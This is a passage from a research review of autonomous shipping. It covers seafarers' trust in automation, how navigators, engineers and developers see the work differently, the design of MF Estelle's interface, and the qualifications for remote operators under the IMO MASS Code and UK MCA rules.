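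Nyce also finds that the participants were concerned about power. They often talked as though people outside the room had already decided how shipping would be automated, and they argued over whether the human or the machine was the "parent" and which was the "child". Nyce takes this as a sign that they felt they had little influence over the decision. Nyce thinks they resist smaller crews partly because they see each cut as a first step towards less professional freedom. On this reading, they are defending safe and efficient operations as they understand them. Nyce recommends designing machines that help people do their work instead of assuming that each new machine should replace someone.

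The transcripts are weaker evidence about ships' officers than Nyce's account may suggest. Lützhöft and Earthy's *Human-Centred Autonomous Shipping* (2024), the book that contains the chapter, describes workshop groups drawn from different parts of the maritime industry. The later conversations brought in people from technology, law, training and operations. Participants were also responding to the plans of the time, which included fully unmanned ships. Nyce notes that most of the business cases for those plans have since disappeared, and leaves open how far mariners' ideas about autonomous machines come from their ideas about their own autonomy.

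Officers were also losing some of that freedom for other reasons. *'Between a Rock and a Hard Place'* (Sampson, Turgo and colleagues, 2019) draws on 303 interviews with navigating officers and engineers on cargo vessels to describe how growing bureaucracy and surveillance led to a loss of trust, and how the resulting fears affected officers' decisions. This makes Nyce's explanation more plausible, because officers who already feel distrusted may see an autonomous ship as a further loss of trust and freedom.

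It also suggests which kinds of automation they would welcome. At HUMANE's final event in 2022, a panellist described a survey of members' attitudes to automation as "surprisingly very positive". The members wanted automation to take over paperwork, maintenance planning and inventory control, and they wanted tools to support their decisions. That would leave them more time for the part of the job that Nyce says they value most.

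### More favourable surveys outside Norway

In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy in Belgium and found a generally positive attitude to AI on the bridge. They ran the survey between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened it, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch.

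The participants imagined they were masters whose watch officer had called them late to a developing close encounter. They looked at chart and traffic images and wrote down what they would do. The researchers then showed them the images again with advice from a "maritime assistant", a name chosen partly to avoid negative reactions to AI. The display showed the assistant's decision and how much speed and rudder had contributed to it. A second scenario was less clear, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by.

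The participants generally disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious, but they were neutral towards statements that expressed confidence in it. Their overall trust was almost the same in both scenarios. Most said the advice had not changed what they intended to do. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in trust by age or sea experience. But with 66 people divided into five groups, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

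These results agree with the Norwegian ones more than they first seem to. The assistant gave advice and the master decided, so it was closer to an autopilot than to an autonomous ship. The participants also shared some of the Norwegian officers' worries, writing about faulty sensors, false satellite positions and junior officers who would no longer learn to judge traffic for themselves.

*ALAM's Ratings' Perceptions of Autonomous Ships* comes closer to contradicting the Norwegian survey. Kamis interviewed students at Malaysia's maritime academy who were training as ratings, the crew members below officer rank. They typically agreed that the idea of autonomous ships could improve safety aboard crewed vessels, while Norwegian seafarers mostly rejected a similar statement. But the students had much less experience than the seafarers, and they seem to have been thinking of technology that would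 help a crew. A fair comparison would require asking working officers in several countries the same questions.

### Trust and performance

None of these surveys can show whether people trust automation the right amount. Researchers assess this using the idea of calibrated trust, which means relying on a system when appropriate while remaining able and willing to question or override it. An officer's trust is well calibrated if it rises and falls with how well the system performs in different conditions.

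Too much trust contributed to the grounding of the Royal Majesty. People can also trust a safety system too little and switch it off. Aalberg mentions a possible example, the cargo ship NCL Salten, which ran aground outside Trondheim in May 2025. Police believed that its bridge watch alarm, which is meant to detect when the officer on watch has stopped responding, was not activated, but Aalberg stresses that nobody knows why it was off.

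The Norwegian average of 4.08 shows that officers trust their equipment, but not whether that trust is justified. The 2.19 for autonomous ships is even harder to judge. In 2023 there were hardly any autonomous ships whose safety record officers could consult, so low trust may have been a reasonable response to a lack of evidence. The Antwerp study did not test whether trust was well calibrated either, because the assistant always gave correct advice. The researchers would have had to include some mistakes to see whether officers can tell good advice from bad.

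Raising trust is therefore a poor goal by itself. A company that persuaded its officers to trust an unreliable system would make its ships less safe.

### What does the scepticism show?

People in the industry can attribute the officers' doubts to self-interest, expert knowledge or fear of the unknown. Each explanation leads to different predictions, some of which the evidence can test.

If officers are defending their jobs or status, those with the most to lose should have the most doubt, and officers should welcome automation that leaves them in charge. The Norwegian results fit this quite well. Proud officers, especially young ones, doubted autonomous ships more, and ferry officers liked a system they could turn off. Aalberg controlled for trust in existing automation, so a general dislike of machines cannot fully explain the link between pride and doubt.

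The evidence suggests that officers' doubts have more to do with status than with fear of losing their jobs, but it is limited on the second point because Aalberg did not ask about job security. The ferry crews showed little sign of worrying about it. Aalberg cites international research as showing the same, but that research found more concern than the citation implies. In *Implications of autonomous shipping for maritime education and training*, Bogusławski, Gil and colleagues (2022) surveyed 450 maritime students around the world in 2020, and half of them considered automation a threat to seafaring jobs. They compare this with 84 per cent of working seafarers in a survey by the Nautilus Federation, a group of maritime unions.

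People can see a threat to seafaring jobs in general without fearing that they will be out of work themselves. About 87 per cent of the students would consider a maritime job ashore, and just over half thought their skills would transfer easily to a shore control centre. Union leaders have also been more optimistic than the 84 per cent would suggest. Freight News quotes David Heindel, who chaired the seafarers' section of the International Transport Workers' Federation, as saying that unions saw increasing automation as an opportunity for safer shipping and better work rather than a threat to jobs. Fear for jobs could still explain some of the variation that Aalberg's model did not.

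If the doubts come from sound knowledge of what machines miss, they should be specific and concern things that seafarers know more about than other people. Many of the 1,009 answers fit this description. The officer who wrote about the bad-weather route knew what ships do in high waves, and the ferry captains knew that cruise ships expected them to give way. Bogusławski and colleagues also found that students of navigation and marine engineering were more sceptical than others about how soon autonomous ships would operate. They suggest that these students had seen enough of the sea to appreciate the difficulties.

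But an officer who knows the sea well may know little about the software. Aalberg compares officers with doctors, who tend to believe they judge complicated cases better than AI, although research shows that people and AI working together often get better results. An expert's doubts can be more detailed and still be wrong. This explanation would also be stronger if experienced officers were clearly more doubtful than beginners, but the Antwerp survey found no such difference in trust.

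If unfamiliarity is the cause, officers should become more trusting as they use the technology. Trust in auto-crossing and auto-docking did grow gradually on the ferries, but the same crews remained sceptical about future automation. Seafarers on domestic ferries, where Norway has introduced some of its most advanced automation, were among the least trusting in the survey, though most of them had probably never worked with those systems. None of the ferry systems that Aalberg studied could avoid a collision by itself, so the crews could be used to automation and still be unfamiliar with an autonomous ship.

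The low trust on ferries also fits the other two explanations. Ferry crews have good reasons for concern because they work close to small boats and may have to evacuate passengers. They are also likely to be among the first whose jobs change. The new ferries on the Lavik–Oppedal crossing, for example, are meant to run with minimal human intervention.

Pride is too weak a predictor to explain most of the officers' doubt, and experience with automation does not remove that doubt. Their knowledge may be sound, but nobody has checked their 12 topics against the performance of an autonomous ship. Status and knowledge are the hardest explanations to separate, because a proud officer may also have thought hard about what could go wrong.

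A trial would help explain officers' doubts better than another questionnaire. Researchers could record each officer's particular doubts, let the officers supervise a vessel that avoids collisions by itself, show them its full test record and question them again. If their doubts came from unfamiliarity with such vessels, their trust should rise generally. If the doubts came from sound knowledge, trust should rise only where the vessel had done well. If the officers were defending their status, they might care less about the record than about keeping the final say.

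Aalberg already recommends part of this, namely that developers share real test results, including disappointing ones, and let seafarers try the systems themselves. Hearing about a system from a conference speaker, or even a colleague, is not enough for them.

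## Where do navigators, marine engineers and system developers see the work differently?

Bridge officers know only part of an automated vessel. On a battery-powered ferry, marine engineers look after the propulsion and charging equipment, and developers understand the software that steers the vessel. No published study seems to have asked all three groups the same questions, so some of the contrasts between them must come from comparing separate studies.

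### The evidence on each group

The best evidence that covers both navigators and marine engineers comes from a study of ro-ro ferries, which vehicles drive on and off. For *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, Man and Persson (2026) visited hybrid and electric ferries, remote operations centres, a pilotage operator and a maritime academy, mostly in the Nordic countries. They watched people work on the bridge and in the engine control room, and interviewed them. Of the 44 participants, 27 had navigational backgrounds and 17 were engineers or technical experts. The researchers coded the interviews and field notes for recurring problems and grouped these into themes.

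The researchers were looking for problems with future remote operation, not comparing professions. They attribute some points to engineers or navigators but many only to "participants", and they don't count how many people in each group held a view. Many participants were predicting what remote work would be like. Both researchers work for ABB, which sells electrical and automation equipment for ships.

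Evidence on developers is less direct. Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022), in *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*, considered a fully autonomous ship that gets into trouble and cannot bring itself to a safe state. They argue that its engineers must have overlooked or misunderstood the danger, or they would have designed the ship to cope. The engineers therefore cannot know in advance exactly what a remote operator will need. Asplund and Ulfvengren investigated which working conditions would help engineers design for such emergencies anyway.

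The researchers held three-hour sessions with eight operators from two Swedish agencies, one that runs pilotage and vessel traffic services and one that runs the country's road ferries. Each operator worked through three to five of ten simulated emergencies on a traffic monitoring system, thinking aloud, while the interviewers supplied extra information and pressed for reasons. The study included no engineers, so its conclusions about them are inferred from what the operators said and did, combined with earlier research on engineering firms.

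### What counts as knowing the vessel's state

Engineers told Man and Persson that they notice abnormal sounds and smells, such as burning insulation, before any reading is high enough to set off an alarm. Participants also mentioned cues that matter more on the bridge, including the motion of the hull, the angle to another vessel and informal contact with boats nearby. Cameras could probably restore some of these cues for a navigator ashore, but an engineer ashore would need a suitable sensor for each kind of fault and would depend much more on alarms.

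The alarms on the ferries were a poor substitute for inspecting the machinery in person. On one hybrid ferry, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mainly because battery sensors failed. On another, engineers said that a blackout could set off hundreds of alarms at once. An engineer ashore can't go and look at the battery, as one on board could, and has to ask somebody instead. At one operations centre, engineers already spent much of their time working out with the crew what was happening on the ship.

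The two groups would also need information at different speeds, although Man and Persson do not make this comparison. Specialists in remote pilotage suggested that a delay of more than about a second may be unacceptable during a time-critical manoeuvre. Someone checking a battery's condition can often wait longer, but has to know whether the sensor is working. On hybrid ferries, staff on the bridge and in the engine control room must also coordinate each change of battery mode, which takes a lot of communication even when they are all on board.

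Developers depend on sensor data and on estimates of how certain the software is. In the Swedish simulation, the ship sent a warning when it met something it could not handle with enough certainty, and a colour-coded diagram showed which components had failed. One operator checked the new route on the chart, where it looked correct, and removed a warning without noticing that several components had failed.

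Another operator said that on a crewed ship you would have called the engine room and got "a yes or no answer", or been told how long the repair would take and whether to reduce the load in the meantime. Navigators have thus partly relied on engineers for their knowledge of the machinery. A diagram shows which part has failed, but not necessarily how the failure will affect the vessel over the next ten minutes. Asplund and Ulfvengren included their diagram to get operators talking about faults and did not intend it as a finished design.

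Asplund and Ulfvengren also expect developers to restrict the ship to a fixed list of information sources, because every extra source gives an attacker another way in. The operators wanted to use sources beyond such a list in an emergency. One said that much of the job was phone calls, such as checking whether divers were in the water. Another asked who would report a diving operation in an area that no authority was watching. Asplund and Ulfvengren conclude that the operator's system should accept uncertain reports, including from the public, and show how certain each one is.

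### What makes a system safe

Developers of safety-critical systems usually identify the hazards, write requirements for avoiding them, and demonstrate before release that the system meets those requirements. This approach works for hazards that someone has thought of.

The Swedish operators judged safety as events unfolded. One was alerted to a group of kayaks and at first dismissed them, since the ship's camera and radar should pick them up easily. The operator then considered that a kayaker might hesitate and turn back. If that happened, the ship's change of course would not be enough and somebody would have to "help out a bit". A developer could write a requirement to cover hesitant kayakers, but only after someone had raised the possibility.

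Experience also misled the operators. Several said that ships meet all the time and that an autonomous ship would have to handle this by itself. When the ship clearly warned them about such a meeting, they sometimes didn't investigate why. They were so used to ordinary traffic that they could mistake a real problem for it.

The ferry navigators wanted automation whose behaviour they could follow. They described systems changing mode during an approach without warning, leaving the crew to react. Some of their doubts about remote operation concerned the engineers' equipment more than the steering. Automatic charging was unreliable on the ferries Man and Persson visited, with badly aligned sensors and failures when the charger connected or disconnected. The researchers do not report a separate definition of safety from the marine engineers, but the complaints about false alarms suggest that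 engineers would give reliable sensors high priority.

Developers also have to consider whether they will be held responsible if the system fails. Asplund and Ulfvengren expect accountability to become the developers' most difficult problem. Suppose a ship has lost its radar and most of its automation, and a remote operator takes control. The remaining software can still estimate where nearby vessels are. The operator badly needs that estimate, but if it is wrong, the engineers who provided it will share responsibility for any resulting collision. A firm could protect itself by withholding such information, which would leave the operator with only rudimentary support.

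This is a prediction, and the study gives no example of a firm that has done it. To make it less likely, Asplund and Ulfvengren recommend that firms bring development and operations closer together, so that engineers quickly hear about odd events and near accidents, including from people outside the company that runs the ships. Firms also need staff who can explain to engineering departments what a pilot or traffic operator means. These departments may also misunderstand each other, because specialists in safety-critical engineering and specialists in new "smart" technology often work in separate communities.

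### What the human is for

Navigators told Man and Persson that automatic collision avoidance lacks the judgement experienced mariners use to interpret ambiguous traffic. On this view, the human's role is to work out what other people at sea are about to do.

Asplund and Ulfvengren describe two possible jobs for the remote operator. If most of the automation has broken down, the operator takes control and the remaining systems assist. If the automation is working but the situation is strange, it may be better for the operator to give the ship hints, such as that a kayaker is turning back, and let it choose what to do. One reason is that operators may see risks the designers missed and then take control when the danger is still slight.

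In the second arrangement, the human supplies information and the machine makes the decision. Officers on the Norwegian ferries liked the reverse, in which the automation was their tool. Nobody has asked them about the second arrangement, but many would probably object because they value their professional independence.

Marine engineers diagnose and repair faults, and only the diagnosis can move ashore. Some of the people Man and Persson interviewed described a change from "dirty hands" mechanical work to digital work on land. One operator imagined two navigators and one engineer looking after four to six vessels. If the navigators divided the vessels between them, each would have two or three, while the engineer would have all of them. Simultaneous faults on two vessels would be harder on the engineer than on either navigator, unless the vessels also needed steering.

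Companies have a financial reason to keep onboard crews small. One remote centre's business model depended largely on reducing these crews, which it said made up 50 to 60 per cent of operating costs on short routes.

Navigators and engineers also disagreed about where control should lie. Some navigators wanted people on board to keep the authority to manoeuvre in the near term. On the engineering side, a proposal from a remote operations centre would make the centre the main controller from the start and transfer authority to the ship only when necessary. Profession may not be the main reason for this difference. People who work at a shore centre have reason to think it can do the job, whatever their training, and the study does not compare engineers at sea with engineers ashore.

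Even experts can underestimate what human operators contribute. One of the Swedish operators called the simulated work a computer game that an interested "fifteen year old" could do, so long as the teenager noticed problems and called in the experts. Asplund and Ulfvengren warn against taking this literally, since the operator was exaggerating to argue that maritime experience was not the main qualification. They also observed that operators who played down the expertise required went on to reason about hazards in very complex ways. Developers who rely on asking users what they know could therefore miss much of it.

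### Who should adapt to whom

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and technology work together, think developers should do more to adapt systems to people. In Maritimt's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, Jooyoung Park, who worked on MF Estelle's interface, says systems should support the way people naturally monitor, interpret and act. In Ocean Autonomy's *When technology takes the night watch*, Ole Andreas Alsos, who heads the Shore Control Lab at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, says developers use knowledge of human factors too little and too late. Lützhöft and Earthy similarly recall a period when engineers eagerly promoted rapid development and much of the industry felt it had to follow but struggled to.

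These descriptions of developers come from other people, and developers might give a different account. They could point out, for instance, that officers cannot say much about a job that does not exist yet. Crews and developers have also both adapted. The Norwegian crews changed how they used auto-crossing, and Industrial Distribution's *Seafarers Have Strong Doubts About the Safety of Autonomous Ships* reports that the ferry company and the developers had been through a very long and ultimately successful development process.

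Despite these disputes, the groups agree on several points. Participants in the ro-ro study wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. The Swedish operators also asked for explanations of the ship's decisions. Navigators and engineers both worried about poor alarms and the loss of physical cues. Hardly anyone in these studies wanted to remove people altogether, which fits the industry's move away from plans for unmanned ships.

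### How designers built MF Estelle's interface

The designers of MF Estelle's screens had to build them before anyone had defined the operator's job. Park and colleagues describe the work in three phases.

1. In 2022 the public saw the autonomy system for the first time, in a trial of the prototype ferry milliAmpere2. The designers learned that the interface had to show the system's status and decisions clearly.
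2. They used these lessons to design an interface for MF Estelle. They struggled to start from the operator's needs, but they completed the interface and it went into use on board.
3. Once the need for a remote operations centre became apparent, the designers held the workshop on the move ashore. It concluded that they needed a comprehensive analysis of the operator's tasks.

In human-centred design, task analysis normally comes before screen design. But the workshop was about a future remote operator, so its conclusion does not mean that nobody had studied the onboard operator's tasks.

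The prototype had a similar problem despite years of research. Aminoff (2025), in *Mapping Human-Centred Design in Innovation-Driven Projects*, counted 12 academic publications and nine student projects on the human side of milliAmpere between 2019 and 2024. Aminoff also rated the ferry and its planned remote centre on a nine-level scale of human readiness, which measures how far a project has shown that people can use a system safely and effectively. The ferry was already in real-world trials, but it had not fully reached level 3, at which a project establishes its human-centred requirements. Aminoff found that none of these requirements could be traced into the technical specifications.

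The project had outlined the roles of remote operator, shore technician and passenger, but had no record of what people would need to maintain the ferry. This suggests that marine engineers' knowledge influenced the design even less than navigators' knowledge did. Aminoff made the assessment alone and from documents, so developers may have used some of the research without recording it.

Krassa's *Human-Machine Interface onboard Passenger Ferry* describes a lack of precedent for an onboard interface for supervising autonomous navigation. Krassa chose navigators as the intended users and had them test two versions. This was a reasonable choice, but it meant that navigators' ideas of what a supervisor needs to see shaped the design.

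### The CRIOP workshop

For the workshop in the third phase, the designers used CRIOP (Crisis Intervention and Operability analysis), a structured method for reviewing control rooms that came out of a late 1980s project on offshore oil production. The current manual, *CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025), combines checklists, which cover the work as designers imagine it, with scenarios, which explore how people actually do it. Operators, designers and managers go through both together. The manual has seven scenarios for remotely controlled ferries, ranging from a fire on board to a lost connection.

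At the workshop, MF Estelle's operator explained his concerns about a remote centre. Park and colleagues report that the group identified four needs:

- an analysis of the tasks, as a basis for designing the centre
- alarms and cameras that keep the remote operator aware of what is happening
- good communication with passengers, vessel traffic staff and emergency centres
- design, training and organisation for critical events, such as a fire on the ferry, a fire in the centre or a collision in heavy traffic

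The move ashore creates the hazard of a fire in the centre, which a review of the ferry alone could easily miss. In their recommendations, Park and colleagues also consider who the remote operators will be and what they will be responsible for, how they will manage passengers on a ferry without a crew, and how the centre will handle emergencies.

Park and colleagues call this the first use of CRIOP on a remote operations centre for autonomous ships. That can only be true of the full method, because Hoem, Veitch and Vasstein (2022), in *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel*, had already adapted its scenario analysis for a prototype shore interface for an autonomous ferry. Park and Stig Ole Johnsen helped write both the workshop paper and the CRIOP manual, so the workshop is not an independent test of the method. It drew on one operator's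 experience, and it could identify problems but not measure how often they would occur.

The manual also includes preliminary guidance on working with AI, written mainly for the oil and gas industry. One of its questions is whether designers have divided tasks according to what people and AI each do well. The alternative is the "left-over principle", by which designers automate as much as they can and give people whatever remains.

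### Traffic staff, skippers and surveyors in Rotterdam

A study at the Port of Rotterdam comes closest to a direct comparison of occupations, although it does not include marine engineers or developers. Boers (2025), in *Securing a human-centered transition at the start of automation projects*, a master's thesis written with the port, interviewed three groups who would deal with a planned uncrewed vessel for measuring water depths. Vessel traffic operators, who value predictability and are already overloaded at times, feared extra work at peak hours. Skippers disliked the idea of working in an office. Surveyors worried about measurement errors and technical faults.

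The left-over principle could easily apply here. If the uncrewed vessel could survey only quiet water, the skippers would be left with the busy areas, which they find intense. Boers instead proposes using remote control to send it into busy areas when traffic is low. This would avoid burdening the traffic operators at peak times, and fewer passing propellers would disturb the surveyors' data. Skippers would still spend some time on the water. One of them would also stay in direct contact with the traffic operators, because the port has no digital traffic service that could communicate with the vessel.

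In the Swedish sessions, a traffic operator described constantly telling crews which ships they would meet and those ships' intended courses, and asking follow-up questions. A vessel that follows its route perfectly but cannot take part in this exchange could still make the operator's job harder.

### How interface design can assign roles

A designer's choice of screens and controls can partly determine who does what when nobody has settled those roles. Stig Ole Johnsen tells Maritimt that system design "is not neutral", because it shapes people's behaviour and decisions.

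In the remote trial of MF Estelle, for example, the centre in Trondheim had a duplicate of the ferry's bridge system and operator interface, according to New Atlas. This makes sense for a trial because the operator already knows the screens, but it also copies the job of looking after one ferry and being ready to steer it.

Park and colleagues describe a different aim for a permanent centre, which is to reduce costs by having fewer people supervise several ferries. Those people would first need to see which ferry required attention. If the company kept the duplicated bridge, an operator would find it hard to look after more than one ferry, and the job would suit a navigator. If it installed a fleet overview with only a few commands for each ferry, the operator would become more of a dispatcher. The company could make either choice when it bought the equipment, without discussing what the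 operator's job should be.

Other projects have made such choices deliberately. Yang designed the Gothenburg interface for a role already defined as supervision with limited intervention. Arvidsson (2025), in *Information at Hand*, designed a mobile interface for semi-autonomous ferries. A crew member could use it to follow the crossing while helping passengers outside the wheelhouse, which makes it easier for a company to combine the two jobs.

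The same reasoning applies to machinery, although nobody has tested it by giving operators different displays and comparing how they divide the work. If the screen shows only a green or red light for the battery, the operator can do little more than call an engineer when it turns red. If it showed temperatures, charging history and the condition of each sensor, an operator who understood this information could investigate the fault, and the company might conclude that it needed fewer engineers.

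## Who is qualified to be a remote operator?

Once a company has decided what its remote operators will see and do, it has to decide whom to hire. Existing rules mostly start from the certificates that seafarers already hold. People in the industry disagree about whether operators need experience at sea, and how much engineering and computing knowledge they also need.

### Sea experience, shore training or both

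The main argument for hiring experienced officers is that they know when something is wrong. *Identifying essential skills and competencies towards building a training framework* (Emad and Ghosh, 2023) quotes a master mariner who thought operators should hold at least a master's licence, because "they need to know when to take over". An operator ashore gets fewer cues than an officer on the bridge, so has to rely more on experience. The Norwegian ferry officers relied on such experience to judge auto-docking.

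According to *Technology and training* (2022), which draws on interviews with specialists and a questionnaire for deck officers, remote operators will need seafaring experience, safety awareness and situational awareness. Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The deck officers were divided over whether remote shipping was an opportunity or a threat. Many worried about job losses, although they supported modernising the industry.

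The opposing argument is that recruiting remote operators from among experienced nautical officers would worsen an existing shortage. In *The professional profile of the remote operator*, Plawenn-Salvini and Gudmestad (2024) point out that shipping already lacks these officers and that many shore jobs compete for them. They suggest considering a new maritime education for people who would work only ashore. To establish first what the job consists of, they examine the modes of remote operation, the operator's tasks and risks, and what an operator can do in an emergency on board. The shortage explains why companies may want another way to recruit operators, but it doesn't show whether people trained ashore would do the job safely.

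Remote operation worsens the shortage of officers if a company adds a remote centre and keeps the officers on its ferries, because it then needs more officers than before. If the centre replaces officers on board, some of them become available for work ashore. In the longer run, though, a company that hires only former officers as operators depends on others continuing to train officers at sea.

A third view is that operators need a seafarer's training plus digital skills. Emad and Ghosh reached this conclusion after interviewing 37 people online, 21 of them from Australia and the others from Norway, Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and Ukraine. They asked four open questions: what skills operators need, whether maritime colleges can teach them, who should teach them, and what is missing from the regulations. They grouped the answers into themes.

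The interviewees largely agreed that operators should first train as seafarers. One master mariner imagined a "smart ship operator's licence" above the ordinary one, with additional subjects including electronics, information systems, satellite communication, artificial intelligence and troubleshooting. The interviewees also wanted operators to be good at communication, problem-solving and leadership.

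This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Twelve of the 37 interviewees were working seafarers and six taught at maritime colleges, but the sample had no group of software developers or working remote operators. Some of the seafarers feared for their jobs, and Emad and Ghosh note that reserving the shore posts for former seafarers could provide work for those who lose their jobs to automation. Many of the interviewees would benefit from the rule they recommended, though they may still be right.

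They agreed less about how much technical knowledge operators needed. One educator thought operators should learn "how to operate, not how to repair". A marine engineer wanted less mechanical and electrical training and more training in electronics and, later, artificial intelligence. Several regulators wanted operators to understand the technology well enough to notice when it was wrong. One cited the Boeing 737 Max crashes as an example of what can happen when people do not fully understand a system.

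The combined approach also leaves open whether one person should have all this knowledge. Emad and Ghosh expect that broadly trained seafarers could fix failures without outside help. A company could instead put a navigator, an engineer and a computer specialist in the same room. Each would still need to know enough about the others' work to recognise when to ask for their help. For example, a navigator who sees the ship's position jump has to suspect a false satellite signal before the computer specialist can investigate it.

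### How the European study derived its competences

The most detailed attempt to define the job is a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, started from the work that a ship requires and derived the training from it:

1. They chose three kinds of ship: a small container ship on short routes, a passenger and vehicle ferry on a one-hour crossing, and a bulk carrier on long voyages. They considered remote control with and without seafarers on board.
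2. They listed the work on each ship, from voyage planning and cargo handling to navigation, maintenance and emergencies. For each task they described who was involved and what information and equipment those people needed. EMSA counts 38 of these task analyses.
3. They sorted the tasks into monitoring, direct control, emergency response and planning, and assigned them to five roles in a remote operations centre.
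4. They worked out what the people in each role would have to know and be able to do, using tables modelled on those in STCW.
5. They designed courses to teach it.

Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023) relied for much of this on people in the industry, whom they list in *CMOROC Appendix G*. They held two workshops with a German working group on autonomous maritime systems and interviewed managers at shipping companies and at the equipment maker Wärtsilä. They also sailed on a ferry between Puttgarden in Germany and Rødby in Denmark and talked to its master, two officers and chief engineer. For each task, they asked who would do it on a remotely controlled ship, whether someone always had to be available, how urgent an intervention would be and how far a machine could take over. They held a third workshop, mainly with staff of maritime universities, to discuss the competences and draft courses.

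Jung and colleagues concluded that operators need the full STCW qualifications, with very few exceptions, to monitor a ship and intervene in its control. Their basic programme is for navigators, engineers and system administrators who already hold a watch officer's certificate. It lasts 15 weeks and is followed by 15 weeks of training on the job. The advanced programme, for senior navigators and engineers, requires a certificate at management level (master or chief engineer). It also lasts 15 weeks and is followed by eight weeks of training on the job.

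This effectively requires sea service, because a watch officer normally needs at least a year of it to get the certificate. The study better supports requiring the knowledge behind the certificate than requiring the year at sea. It began with the tasks that crews do now, as crews and their employers described them, so it was likely from the outset to find that operators need an officer's competences. It did not test whether people could acquire those competences in a simulator or a remote centre.

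It is also unclear whether system administrators would qualify. They might do so through the STCW certificate for electro-technical officers, who look after a ship's electrical and electronic systems, since Jung and colleagues also examined that certificate's competences. An administrator from an ordinary computing job would apparently have to go to sea first. The researchers offer the courses as proposals and acknowledge that people may not yet know enough about the future job to write final guidelines.

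### What the MASS Code leaves to flag states

In June 2023, IMO's safety committee noted a common position that the STCW convention applies to seafarers on board a MASS but not to operators and masters in a remote operations centre. The MASS Code would therefore have to set the training requirements for people ashore, using STCW as a basis, according to Marine Link's *IMO Agrees on Relevance of STCW to Autonomous Shipping* (2023). Two years later, Marine Link reported in *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025) that the chapter on the human element was the main one negotiators still had to finish.

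The chapter as adopted looks contradictory. The flag state "may" consider STCW's training and watchkeeping standards for roles in a remote centre, but remote operators "should" have qualifications at least at the level STCW requires. They should also receive additional training in remote operations, show that they can do the work, and get to know the particular ship and centre.

These provisions are compatible because IMO lets a flag state choose whether to apply STCW's own rules to the centre, but expects operators to be as well qualified as those rules would require. The Code also gives the flag state a legal way to apply STCW's rules. Under STCW, an officer on watch must be on the bridge or somewhere directly associated with it, such as the chartroom. A flag state may treat the remote centre as such a place, or as part of the machinery space, even if the ship is across an ocean.

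Germany's earlier *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) would have required remote operators who keep watches to hold STCW qualifications "as if they were seafarers serving on board a seagoing ship". The draft named the UK, the Netherlands, Spain and several seafarers' organisations as co-sponsors. The adopted Code leaves more room for interpretation because it refers to a level of qualification instead. This could allow a flag state to accept people trained ashore, though the wording doesn't show that IMO intended this.

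Each flag state therefore has several decisions to make:

- Will it insist on an STCW certificate, or accept other proof of equal competence?
- Does that level include time at sea, or only the knowledge and skills that officers usually acquire there?
- Does an operator who looks after both navigation and machinery need a deck certificate, an engineer's certificate or both?
- How long should the training in remote operations last, and who should assess it?
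- Does work in a remote centre count as sea service when an operator renews a certificate?

Two countries could both follow the Code and set very different qualifications for remote operators. One might admit only certified officers, while the other might approve a college course with no time at sea. A centre that operates ships under both flags might then have to hire only people who meet the stricter standard, or limit some operators to certain ships.

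IMO explicitly allows flag states to count remote work towards renewing a certificate. This makes a career ashore practical for officers, who would otherwise have to return to sea or find another way to renew. But it weakens the link between the certificate and recent sea experience, because an operator could still hold a valid officer's certificate after 15 years in a remote centre without having been to sea in that time.

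A flag state can base its training standard on an existing one. The classification society DNV has published a competence standard for remote control centre operators and a scheme for certifying them, which it describes in *Supporting remote control operations in shipping* as the industry's first. A private standard can help a government decide what to test, but the government still has to decide whether passing is enough to qualify someone as an operator.

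The Code also applies only to cargo ships, so the qualifications for operating a small passenger ferry are still left to national law. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to MASS of less than 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable. The Code is non-mandatory even for cargo ships, and in *Maritime Safety at the IMO*, the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, describes the provision on STCW as a decision "for the present".

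### The British rules and pilot framework

The UK has made more of these decisions than most of the literature has, at least for small vessels. The Workboat Code, the British safety code for small commercial vessels, applies the certificate requirements for crewed vessels to remote operators. *MGN 703* (2024), a guidance notice from the Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) on operators of uncrewed vessels under the Code, adds training in remote operations, radio, cyber security, the company's procedures, and the particular centre and vessel.

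Its suggested syllabus covers much that an officer would not learn on a bridge. Operators should be able to explain how cameras and screens affect their perception of depth and distance, and how a delay in the connection affects steering. They should know which functions to prioritize when the connection is poor, and what the vessel will do if the connection is lost. They should also understand their responsibility for intervening when automated systems control the navigation.

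In June 2025 the agency added a voluntary scheme, MCA's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* (2025), which leaves the notice in force. The scheme covers uncrewed vessels under 24 metres long and 500 gross tonnage. It creates a certificate of proficiency that remote operators hold in addition to an ordinary maritime certificate of competency. MCA's *Remote Operator Roles and Functions Descriptor* (2025) and *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025) divide operators into two levels of responsibility.

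| | Operational level | Management level |
|---|---|---|
| Role | May take charge of a navigational watch, but not serve as master | May serve as master |
| Maritime certificate | A suitable workboat certificate, an STCW certificate at operational level, or a fishing vessel deck officer's certificate | A suitable workboat certificate, an STCW certificate at management level, or a fishing vessel deck officer's certificate with an added conversion |
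| Course in remote operation | At least 40 hours | At least another 40 hours |
| Earlier service as a remote operator | None | At least 120 hours over 15 days or more |

This scheme accepts workboat and fishing certificates, so it is more open than the master mariner in the Australian study would have liked. The maritime certificate still limits what the operator may do. For example, someone certified only for coastal waters may not keep watch over a vessel in mid-ocean, even from the same workstation.

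The MCA's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) allows up to eight hours of teaching a day, so the first course could take as little as five days. Operators who want to reach management level then serve in a centre, complete a book of tasks and get testimonials from the company and the master before taking the second course. To keep the certificate valid, operators must take a refresher course and work at least 400 hours over at least 50 days in five years. The required hours average 80 a year, or about two weeks of full-time work.

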